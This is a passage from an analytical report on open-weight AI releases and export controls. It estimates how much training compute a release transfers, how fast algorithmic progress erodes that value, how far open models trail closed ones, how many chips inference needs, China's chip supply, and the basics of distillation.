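A developer can choose which stage of a model to publish. Moonshot released both the base and post-trained versions of *Kimi K2*. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it released the post-trained version, which Cursor then trained further. A developer that wanted to keep a commercial advantage could instead publish the base model and sell access to the version trained with RL.

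In the example above, publishing only the base model would transfer 10²⁵ operations in either version. The developer would withhold 41% of the chip-hours if RL took 20% as many operations as pretraining, and 78% if it took 100%. It would also keep the practice tasks private. The release would still be useful to a company with a few thousand chips and good engineers, which could add its own RL, but much less useful to a ministry that wanted a finished assistant.

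This makes the label "open-weight" less informative about how much compute a release transfers than it was in 2024. Two developers could announce pretraining runs of the same size and publish files of the same size, yet transfer very different amounts of compute.

### Counting attempts towards a threshold

A compute threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the withdrawn US control on weights, needs a rule for whether to count the compute a model uses to generate its own attempts during RL. The US control counted the operations used to generate unpublished text from a single model if training on that text took more than a tenth of the training operations. On a literal reading, such text includes RL attempts. In the version of the example with the smaller RL stage, the updates take 13% of the training operations, so generation would count. If RL took only 10% as many operations as pretraining,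 the updates would take 7%, and generation would not count.

Counting or excluding generation changes the total little, because generation is only a quarter of the operations in RL. Excluding it lowers the count from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.15 × 10²⁵ in one version and from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.75 × 10²⁵ in the other. A regulator concerned with chips would have more reason to worry about utilisation. A developer that uses 10²⁶ operations mostly for RL occupies about three times as many chips as one that uses them for pretraining, though both reach the threshold at the same operation count.

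The two developers may also end up with very different models. If the developer in the example increased RL tenfold from parity, its total would rise from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and cross the threshold. On Ord's estimate, this would improve the model about as much as letting the old one think for three times as long, which anyone with the old weights and enough chips could do without any training. On Epoch AI's view of RL, the new model might also do some tasks that the old one could not. The operation count would be the same in either case, so a regulator would have to test the model to find out.

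## How fast the compute in a trained model loses value

The number of operations that went into a released model never changes, but the model still loses value. Its replacement compute, the amount other developers would need to match it, falls over time. The model also drops further behind the best ones as stronger models appear. Replacement compute matters to a company that downloads weights to save chips, while an army that wants an advantage over a rival cares more about the distance from the best models.

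### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that reduces the training compute needed for a given capability. Researchers measure it by tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If the first model to reach a certain test score took 10²⁵ operations to train, and a year later another developer reaches that score with 2 × 10²⁴, the requirement has fallen fivefold, so the yearly factor g is 5.

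Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate g. Researchers can pick a score, find each model that reached it with less compute than any model before, and draw a line through them on a graph of compute against release date, whose slope gives g. They can also fit a statistical model in which capability depends on both compute and date, and work out how much compute a year of progress is worth. Both methods need a release date, a score and a compute figure for every model, but developers often keep the compute secret. Tests also become too easy within a few years, so researchers can rarely follow one score for long.

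In the standard estimate, published in 2024, Ho and colleagues used models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, halving about every eight months. Later estimates are mostly higher, partly because they include some of the gains from post-training. Epoch AI's best guess for all training compute is now tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

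### Replacement compute after one, two and three years

If g stays constant, the calculation is simple:

replacement compute after t years = original compute ÷ g^t

The table applies it to a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, at the 2024 rate and at Epoch AI's current guess. The chip counts assume 35% utilisation.

| Years after release | Operations at g = 3 | H100s for one year | Operations at g = 10 | H100s for one year |
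|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 9,200 | 10²⁶ | 9,200 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,100 | 10²⁵ | 920 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 10²⁴ | 92 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 340 | 10²³ | 9 |

The difference matters for the November 2026 rule on rented computing. On the day of release, a Chinese company with the 760 or so H100s that it can rent at one site without a licence would need twelve years to match the model. After about 27 months if g is 3, or 13 months if g is 10, replacement compute falls to what those chips can do in one year. The company could then train an equivalent model if it had the data and knew the current methods.

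The last row of the table also shows why the formula is unreliable when extrapolated very far. Nine H100s seem far too few to reproduce a model that recently needed thousands. Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about applying a constant rate to past progress. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek's methods about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's had been. The two designs do not look different enough to explain a gap that large.

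The formula also assumes the original developer used its compute efficiently. If a company wastes half its compute, a competent rival could match the model with half the operations on the day of its release. Replacement compute then starts at half the embodied compute and falls from there.

### Why estimates of the rate differ so much

The fastest widely circulated estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability declines. This is the relevant quantity for a released model. The paper doesn't address the harder question of how much improved methods raise the capability of the best models at a given level of compute. Catch-up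 progress may be faster than this, because followers know that the capability is possible and can train on text written by a stronger model.

MIRI took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it fitted a line at each of a dozen score levels to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell. The median line implied a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average implied nearly 60-fold. The lines varied from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold, because some rested on only a few models released within months of each other. MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

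A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected in the comments that two inefficient models, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, had set the starting points, which made any competent successor look like a breakthrough. Recalculating without them lowered the average to 44-fold a year and left the median at 16-fold, and the reader withdrew that objection. The reader still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, but agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress. The reader predicted that the compute needed to reach one score level would fall about 13-fold between September 2025 and September 2026.

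Epoch AI gives an extreme example of the same difficulty. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. This gap mostly reflects a difference between two companies. Treating it as a trend would imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls fivefold every month, or about 240 million-fold a year. Statistical models have a related weakness because they often assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. One critic of Epoch AI's earlier work calculated that this assumption could have made its estimate up to nine times too high.

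Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know what they changed. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. The two improvements were largely independent, so together they reduced it about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year.

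That is far below Epoch AI's guess, but Patel and Han studied only pretraining, and their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than the run in the table. Scale matters because some methods help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In that example, a mixture-of-experts design might save about a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient.

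A research group at MIT measured the effect by comparing a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating these results to 10²³ operations, about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, implies a gain of more than 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that innovations that help equally at every scale account for less than a tenth of the total.

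If this pattern holds at today's scale, the compute in a very large model loses value faster than the compute in a small one, and no single g describes both. Patel and Han suspect the opposite for data. They think careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little spare capacity, while a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm.

Epoch AI, MIRI and MIRI's critic all expect catch-up to be faster than threefold a year, so the g = 3 column in the table is best treated as a slow case. The g = 10 column is a rough central case, and its third-year figure is doubtful.

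### What OpenAI's loss curve can and cannot show

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of progress that does not depend on benchmarks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The lower the probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, the higher the loss. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

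According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old pace, but takes about a year at the new one.

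METR's graph plots loss against release date, whereas g compares models by the compute they used, so the graph doesn't show that g is now seven times as large. A developer can lower its loss by using better methods or more operations. Suppose a new model performs as if its developer had used 30 times as much compute with the old methods. The developer may have used 3 times as many operations with methods 10 times as efficient, or 10 times as many with methods 3 times as efficient. Only the improvement in methods reduces the number of operations a rival would need to match an older model.

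*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous commentator, attributes the timing of the break to OpenAI's return to larger pretraining runs after two years of failing to scale them up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as the result of two years of research. On this account, part of the sudden fall in loss came from more chips, and part came from improvements that OpenAI had made gradually since 2024 but used all at once. Crediting the whole fall to 2026 would make g look too low for the earlier years and too high for 2026.

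Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply for Anthropic, which published its own loss curve in December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that in OpenAI's data, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes this difference largely to reinforcement learning. Loss alone would have shown almost no algorithmic progress in those years, when test scores suggested that it was fast.

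In 2026 the two measures disagreed in the other direction. Loss broke sharply from its trend, but two broad indices of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR published on December 5 to explain the gap: models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a better base model may not yet make the most of long reasoning. Until the disagreement is explained, the loss curve is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026 but weak evidence about how fast a complete model loses value.

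OpenAI's sample is small and consists of code, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. One possible cause is that recent developers train on more code. Ivanov tested this for open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* and found that loss on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mix gave similar results. That is reassuring, though Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models.

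Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and estimated how their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depended on the base model's loss and the release date. Among models whose bases had equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release date, about half the rate at which the best open-weight models were improving. Better post-training therefore seems to make a base model of a given quality more useful each year. An old base model would then keep some of its value for a company that can retrain it with newer methods, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

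### Falling prices are a different measure

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative technology. This figure is easy to confuse with g because it is close to the middle of the estimates for g. But it measures what a customer pays to run a model on the test, not the training compute, which the developer uses once, beforehand.

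Cheaper chips, more efficient software and competition all lower the price of running a model, and none of them has to do with training. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes using historical prices for running benchmarks. They looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. That figure still measures the cost of running models, not of training them.

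Price and training compute can also move in opposite directions. A small model costs less to run than a large one, and a developer can make up for its size by training it on much more text than would be economical if training were the only cost. Patel and Han say that leading developers use up to 100 times the economical amount. A customer then pays less for the same score, but a rival would need more chips to reproduce the model. A government that used the 13-fold figure as g would therefore underestimate how much training compute a release had saved its recipient.

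### How far open models trail closed ones

A released model also loses value when developers release better ones. Epoch AI tracks this with the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI reported a four-month lag for the best open-weight models in the first months of 2026, which corresponded to an average gap of 8 ECI points.

One way to compute such a lag is to find when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, with an ECI score of 151.6. According to Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, the first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on November 18, 2025, which gives a lag of five months. Kimi K2.5, released in January with a score of 148.2, lagged GPT-5 by almost six months.

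The best models gain about 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's trend, so an 8-point gap corresponds to nearly six months. Epoch AI compares the gap to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months. The same few models can therefore seem four, six or eight months behind, depending on the method.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, the model lagged by more than eight months, and at the high end it was ahead of every closed model released before it. The uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller than this suggests, because errors in the index are likely to affect similar models in similar ways, but a change of a month or two in the reported lag still means little.

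The lag also depends on the task. On cybersecurity tasks, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

Ivanov's figures suggest that the gap may be growing slowly. Using Epoch AI's method, he found that the best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year, compared with 16.6 for the best models overall. If both trends continued, the gap would widen each year by about 3 points, or a little over two months of progress at the frontier.

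Individual models fall behind much faster than open models as a group, because the group keeps adding new releases. Kimi K2.6 was about 8 points behind the strongest closed model the week it came out. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a record score of 174, by Epoch AI's count, and Kimi K2.6 was 22 points behind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as earlier models, so each release now falls behind sooner. One of the four measures in that analysis showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

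### Abilities that do not decay

Neither kind of ageing makes a model worse at anything. A model that can translate a contract or identify a dissident from writing samples can still do so after the compute needed to replace it has fallen a hundredfold and ten better models exist. Critics of open weights can therefore reasonably object that the word "depreciation" is misleading.

In a recent controlled test, for example, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model studied Mozilla's security patches for the browser before they reached users, and used them to work out which flaws to exploit. Nobody can withdraw that ability from people who have the weights, and a stronger closed model does not remove it.

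But whether the ability stays useful depends on the opposition it faces. GLM 5.3's attacks relied on the delay between a patch's release and its installation, and software makers can shorten that delay or use better models to find flaws first. A military planning system can also lose value when an opponent has a newer one, as can a coding product that competes for customers. A model keeps its value much longer in uses with no opponent, such as summarising documents, or with a weak one, such as surveillance of people who cannot defend themselves.

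Falling replacement compute affects this objection too. A harmful ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reproduce today may take 10²⁴ in two years if g is 10, and by then many companies could train a model with it from scratch. In that case, publishing the weights makes the ability widely available only a year or two earlier. If g is 3, or if few organisations have the skills to use the new methods, publishing the weights makes a much larger difference.

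### Who gains from better methods

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better methods give developers with little compute access to capabilities that used to be out of their reach, and at the same time let developers with a lot of compute reach capabilities that nobody had before.

Suppose one developer can use 10²⁶ operations on a training run and another can use 10²⁴, and methods become ten times as efficient. The smaller developer can now build what used to take 10²⁵ operations, and the larger one what would have taken 10²⁷, so the hundredfold gap remains. If nobody publishes weights, the smaller developer matches the larger one's current model only after the compute needed to reproduce that model has fallen a hundredfold. This takes two years if the compute falls tenfold each year (g = 10) and a little over four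 if it falls threefold (g = 3).

A published model shortens that wait to the time by which open models lag the frontier, recently between four and eight months on Epoch AI's index. This is the main way a release weakens a chip restriction, and it helps those with the fewest chips most. A country whose developers are only a factor of three behind in compute would wait only about six months anyway if g is 10, so downloading the model saves it little time.

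Followers sometimes catch up faster than this arithmetic predicts. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and its estimate for Kimi K2.5 is 5.8 × 10²⁴. By these estimates, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5's score in under six months with about an eleventh of the compute. If g is 10, that should take just over a year. The estimate for GPT-5 may be wrong, Moonshot's methods may be unusually good, or Moonshot may have saved compute by training on the outputs of stronger models (see "Training new models on the outputs of open-weight models").

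Methods that help more at larger scale widen the larger developer's lead, even if a smaller developer adopts them on the same day. The smaller developer would then need less compute each year to match old capabilities, while the newest ones moved further out of its reach.

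## The chips needed to run a released model

A company or government that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Critics of chip controls sometimes describe released models as a way to get advanced AI "without the chips". The downloader doesn't need the chips that trained the model, but the number it needs to run the model depends on how many copies it wants to run at once.

### Memory, bandwidth and arithmetic

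A chip works quickly only on weights in its own fast memory, so a group of chips must hold the whole file between them. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights come to 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, which would fill ten H200s or fifteen H20s. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes and needs a few more chips.

| Chip | Fast memory | Chips to hold 1.4 TB | Chips to hold 1.56 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 18 | 20 |
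| H20 | 96 GB | 15 | 17 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 10 | 12 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 | 9 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 5 | 6 |

Chips usually come in servers of eight, and software splits a model most easily across a round number of them, so working set-ups are larger. vLLM is a widely used program for running models, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives the minimum as eight B300s or sixteen B200s, both from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Hyperstack, a cloud company, got K3 working on 32 of the older H100s at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Renting eight B300s costs $160,000 to $210,000 a year at the prices in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*.

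The memory left over holds the working context, a store of intermediate results for everything the model has read and written in a session. In Kimi K2.6, each token of context takes about 35 kilobytes. K3 needs less because 69 of its 93 layers keep a summary of fixed size, and only the other 24 store results for every token. That comes to about 12 kilobytes a token, based on the dimensions in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

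Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed recorded coding sessions on different chips. The median request had 88,000 tokens of context, which takes up about 1.1 gigabytes in K3. Sixteen H200s have almost 700 gigabytes free after loading K3, enough in principle for about 600 such sessions at once. However, serving software sometimes stores the same context on every chip, which would cut the number to about 40.

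Memory speed limits how fast the model generates text, because the chips must reread the active weights for each token. For a single user of K3, that means reading about 52 gigabytes per token. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, calculates that a server with K3 in ordinary memory could generate at most 11 tokens a second, and far fewer in practice.

When many people share a model, their tokens go to different experts, so the chips must read nearly the whole file at every step. Sixteen H200s would take about 20 milliseconds per step, which would give each user at most 50 tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that real systems reach about 30% of the theoretical speed of their memory, which would lower that maximum to 15. Developers recover much of the loss with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large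 one checks them all in a single pass. On sixteen GB300s, close relatives of the B300, speculative decoding raised K3's speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens a second.

All the users in a batch share each reading of the weights, so adding another user takes little extra time until the chips reach the limit of their arithmetic speed. Epoch AI calculated that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 reaches that limit at about 870 simultaneous users with 8,000 tokens of context each, and at about 130 users with 25,000. Chips serving only a handful of users do the same reading but produce far fewer tokens each. This is probably one reason Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for K3, although eight can hold it.

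Arithmetic speed matters most while the model reads its input, since it can process all the text at once. Each token takes two operations per active weight, so K3 needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations to read 88,000 tokens. At peak 8-bit speed, sixteen H200s do this in 0.6 seconds and seventeen H20s in 3.6 seconds. But the H20 reads its memory almost as fast as the H200, so using it slows the model much less when writing an answer than when reading a long document.

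### From one server to a million agents

An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment and reading the results. At every step the model takes in its whole history, most of which is already stored from earlier steps. Estimates of how many agents a chip can run therefore depend on how one counts the stored tokens.

SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 tokens a second for each B300 running K3 when every user gets 50 tokens a second. That figure counts all the context agents send, stored or not. The agents in the recorded sessions took in very roughly 100 to 200 tokens for each token they wrote, so an agent that writes 50 tokens a second accounts for 5,000 to 10,000 tokens a second in that count. A server with eight B300s can therefore support five to ten such agents, at a cost of about $2 to $5 an hour each. At 30 tokens a second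 per agent, the server can support about twice as many.

A test by the cloud company Lambda points to the same range. Sixteen B200s answered 32 requests at once, but at only 9 tokens a second per request. Their combined output was about 300 tokens a second, the same as six agents each writing 50 tokens a second.

Other tests give much larger numbers, as the table shows. Its last column scales each result up to a million sessions.

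| Model and source | Chips in the set | Sessions at once | Tokens per second per session | Chips for a million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, from SemiAnalysis' figures | 8 B300s | 5–10 | 50 | 0.8–1.6 million |
| Kimi K3, Lambda | 16 B200s | 32 | 9 | 500,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues | 8 B300s | 384 | not stated | 21,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 with 128,000 tokens of context, Epoch AI | 72 GB200s or GB300s | 300 | 35 | 240,000 |
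| Kimi K2.6 with 25,000 tokens of context, Epoch AI | 72 GB200s or GB300s | 3,600 | 35 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active weights, less than half as many as K3. The replayed sessions also kept their original timing, so many of the 384 sessions were probably idle at any moment while a programmer read or typed. Epoch AI considered an even smaller model and assumed that the chips process the whole context again for every request, so its row for long contexts is too pessimistic for agents.

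The top row is the best guide for agents that run on K3 continuously. A million of them would need about a million B300s. NVIDIA had sold 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that those made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. By comparison, a training run of 10²⁶ operations occupies about 9,200 H100s for a year. Using a model on the scale of a large economy takes far more chips than its final training run did.

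### Ord's argument about inference

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that model weights become less valuable as models reason for longer and use more compute per task. He cites a 2023 Epoch AI study by Villalobos and Atkinson, which suggests that ten times more inference compute on a task can help as much as three to ten times more pretraining compute. If training compute stays near the level of GPT-5 while compute per task grows a hundredfold, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. A thief who steals the weights would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for inference, which would make up most of the total cost. Openly published weights would also lose value, both to people who would use them well and to those who would misuse them.

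The premise about training has not held. OpenAI returned to larger pretraining runs, and its pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than before. Newer weights are therefore valuable in themselves, and K3 can do things that K2 could not do with any amount of extra thinking. But larger models also need more compute to run. K3 uses more than three times as many active weights per token as K2 did, so inference compute has grown for a reason that Ord did not emphasise.

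The rest of the 2026 evidence supports his view. Quilici and colleagues report that agents now make up most of the traffic on commercial systems, and that OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April. K3 always reasons before answering, and users can adjust only how much. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. At about one K3 agent per B300, running millions of agents would take millions of chips.

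Soon after Moonshot launched K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions, as Interconnects noted, although customers could still use the model through its API. Moonshot had the weights, the engineers and the best knowledge of how to run the model, but it did not have enough chips to meet demand.

### How developers and the world divide their compute

Combining estimates from different sources gives a rough division of a developer's compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute spending about evenly between R&D and inference. If final training runs took a tenth of R&D compute, as in 2024, they used about 5% of the total, and experiments and other research used about 45%. Inference took 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and less than a third in the first half of 2026. At Anthropic's 2025 split, final runs would have used 6% to 14% of the total if they took 10% to 23%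 of R&D compute, the range across the three companies with published estimates.

A company that downloads a model's weights does not need to do the final training run, or perhaps some of the experiments. To serve as many customers as OpenAI with a downloaded model of similar size, it would still need about half as many chips as OpenAI.

Anyone without enough chips to run a released model could try to rent them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. But competition for the rest is growing. In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated that all the GB200s and GB300s in the world could produce 20 billion output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 if requests were short, but only 500 million if each request came with 128,000 tokens of context. It estimated potential demand at 200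 million to 4 billion tokens a second, based partly on how heavily engineers at Apple and Meta use AI. The world may therefore already be short of chips for requests with long contexts.

Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year and demand to grow about tenfold. Its estimate of demand is rough because nobody knows how large the models behind the published token counts are. Capacity has since grown somewhat faster than expected. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for running agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power had risen 2.6-fold. That growth in capacity is still less than half the estimated growth in demand. If the shortage persists, the price of running large models will rise, including for people who hold weights but no chips.

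### China's chips

Chinese companies run their models on domestic chips and on American chips that are bought, rented or smuggled. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario about AI development published in 2025, estimated China's share of the world's AI compute at around 12% and projected that it would stay there. By that estimate, China has about as much AI compute as OpenAI.

Chinese chips have been good enough to run strong models for some time. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that the cloud company SiliconFlow was running DeepSeek's R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips within a couple of weeks of the model's release. Later that year, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ran from its first day on Ascend chips and on those of another Chinese maker, Cambricon. Some developers have also trained models on Chinese chips, including Baidu, which used a cluster of more than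 5,000 of its own. Running a model is easier than training one because each group of chips serving it needs very fast links only within the group, and engineers can tune the software for a few popular models. Many of the new Chinese designs are mainly for inference.

AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) put Huawei's 2025 production at 805,000 Ascend chips, well short of domestic demand. Analysts expected production to fall in 2026 unless Huawei could import more high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that AI chips use and US rules restrict. Huawei doesn't plan to release a chip that matches the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest. These estimates are a year old, and BIS has considered licences for H200s since January 2026, so China may have more chips now than they imply.

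China's shortage of memory is a problem because both the size of the model a chip can help hold and the speed at which it writes depend on memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes, which it reads at about 40% of the B300's speed. If all 805,000 chips were 910Cs, had software as good as NVIDIA's and ran only K3, they could support 200,000 to 400,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, by the measure used above. That would be a large workforce for a ministry or a technology company, but small for a country of 1.4 billion people.

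In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan (2025) argues on similar grounds that compute still determines how widely a country can use AI, even as models become cheaper to train. She quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Chip controls therefore limit how much a country can use a model it has already downloaded, though a country that needs little compute may not be affected.

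### Uses that need only a few copies

Ord himself makes such an exception. Someone who wants answers to a few hard questions, such as how to obtain a biological weapon, does not need to serve millions of customers and can use a great deal of compute on each question. The more the extra compute improves the answers, the greater the number of models that are good enough for the purpose.

The sixteen B200s in Lambda's test would generate about 26 million tokens a day. That would be plenty for a team working on one scientific problem, or for a military staff summarising intelligence reports and checking plans. A thousand K3 agents would need roughly 800 to 1,600 B300s, costing perhaps $20–40 million a year. Intelligence services can afford that, and the smuggling network that the US Justice Department broke up in 2025 had handled thousands of chips. Copies that do AI research could matter out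 of proportion to their number (see "Released models as a source of research capacity").

Cyber operations need even fewer chips. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, and in October it was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity on Epoch AI's index. It is a further-trained version of a model with 744 billion parameters. Its weights fit on three H200s at 4 bits per parameter, or on a single server with eight H200s at 8 bits. Chip controls would prevent this kind of use only if they cut a country's chip supply to almost nothing.

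Smaller models make a limited supply of chips go further. Developers can shrink a model by rounding its weights more coarsely than its makers intended. A 2-bit version of Kimi K2.6 takes up about 340 gigabytes instead of nearly 600, with some loss of quality. Small models have also improved a lot. Quilici and colleagues remark that Alibaba's Qwen3.8, at 27 billion parameters, easily beats NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. Rounded to 4 bits, Qwen3.8 would fit on one good gaming card. A government that wants to sort through intercepted messages may do better with a thousand copies of such a model than with one copy of K3.

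Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a given test score also falls about 13-fold a year. A country under export controls gets only some of this gain. It benefits from better small models and better software because developers publish both. For example, vLLM supports speculative decoding for K3 with a small model that anyone can download. Export controls block most of the gains from new hardware. Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 gave twelve times as much performance per dollar as an H100 on the open model Qwen3.5, but US rules keep the B300 out of China.

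The most striking comparison of old and new chips overstates how much the hardware matters. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* shows the GB300 processing 169 times as many K3 tokens per chip as the H200, the best American chip that China can hope to get a licence for. The H200's result is the same at every speed setting and comes from about one session at a time, while the GB300 handled dozens. It probably rests on a single early run. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the H200's poor result mainly to missing software, since neither NVIDIA nor vLLM's programmers had tuned K3 for that generation of chips. Those chips ran DeepSeek's R1 well for a long time because programmers kept working on it.

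An H200 has about half as much memory as a GB300 and reads it at 60% of the speed. With equally good software, the gap in token generation speed might shrink to a few-fold. Chinese companies that have H200s and no prospect of newer chips have the strongest reason to write that software. Moonshot published fast routines for K3's new kind of layer, and an independent programmer soon adapted them for the H100.

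## Training new models on the outputs of open-weight models

A company that has downloaded a large model can use it to make a smaller one. It runs the large model for a few weeks, saves the outputs and trains another model on them. Developers call this distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. Distillation can save compute because the student needs less training to reach a given level of performance and, if it is small, fewer chips to run.

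### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), in which three Google researchers sought to compress large neural networks into ones small enough to use in products. They observed that a trained network's unlikely answers contain information. Given a photograph of a BMW, a network may assign "garbage truck" a very small probability, but still many times the probability it assigns "carrot". An ordinary training label gives only the right answer, while a smaller "student" network that copies all the larger "teacher" network's probabilities also learns which things look alike, so it can often train on far fewer examples.

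An accurate teacher may put so much probability on the right answer that the others are too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the probabilities. A network computes a score z for each option and converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. If the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%. The student trains at the same raised temperature to minimise

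loss = λ × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − λ) × H(y, q′)

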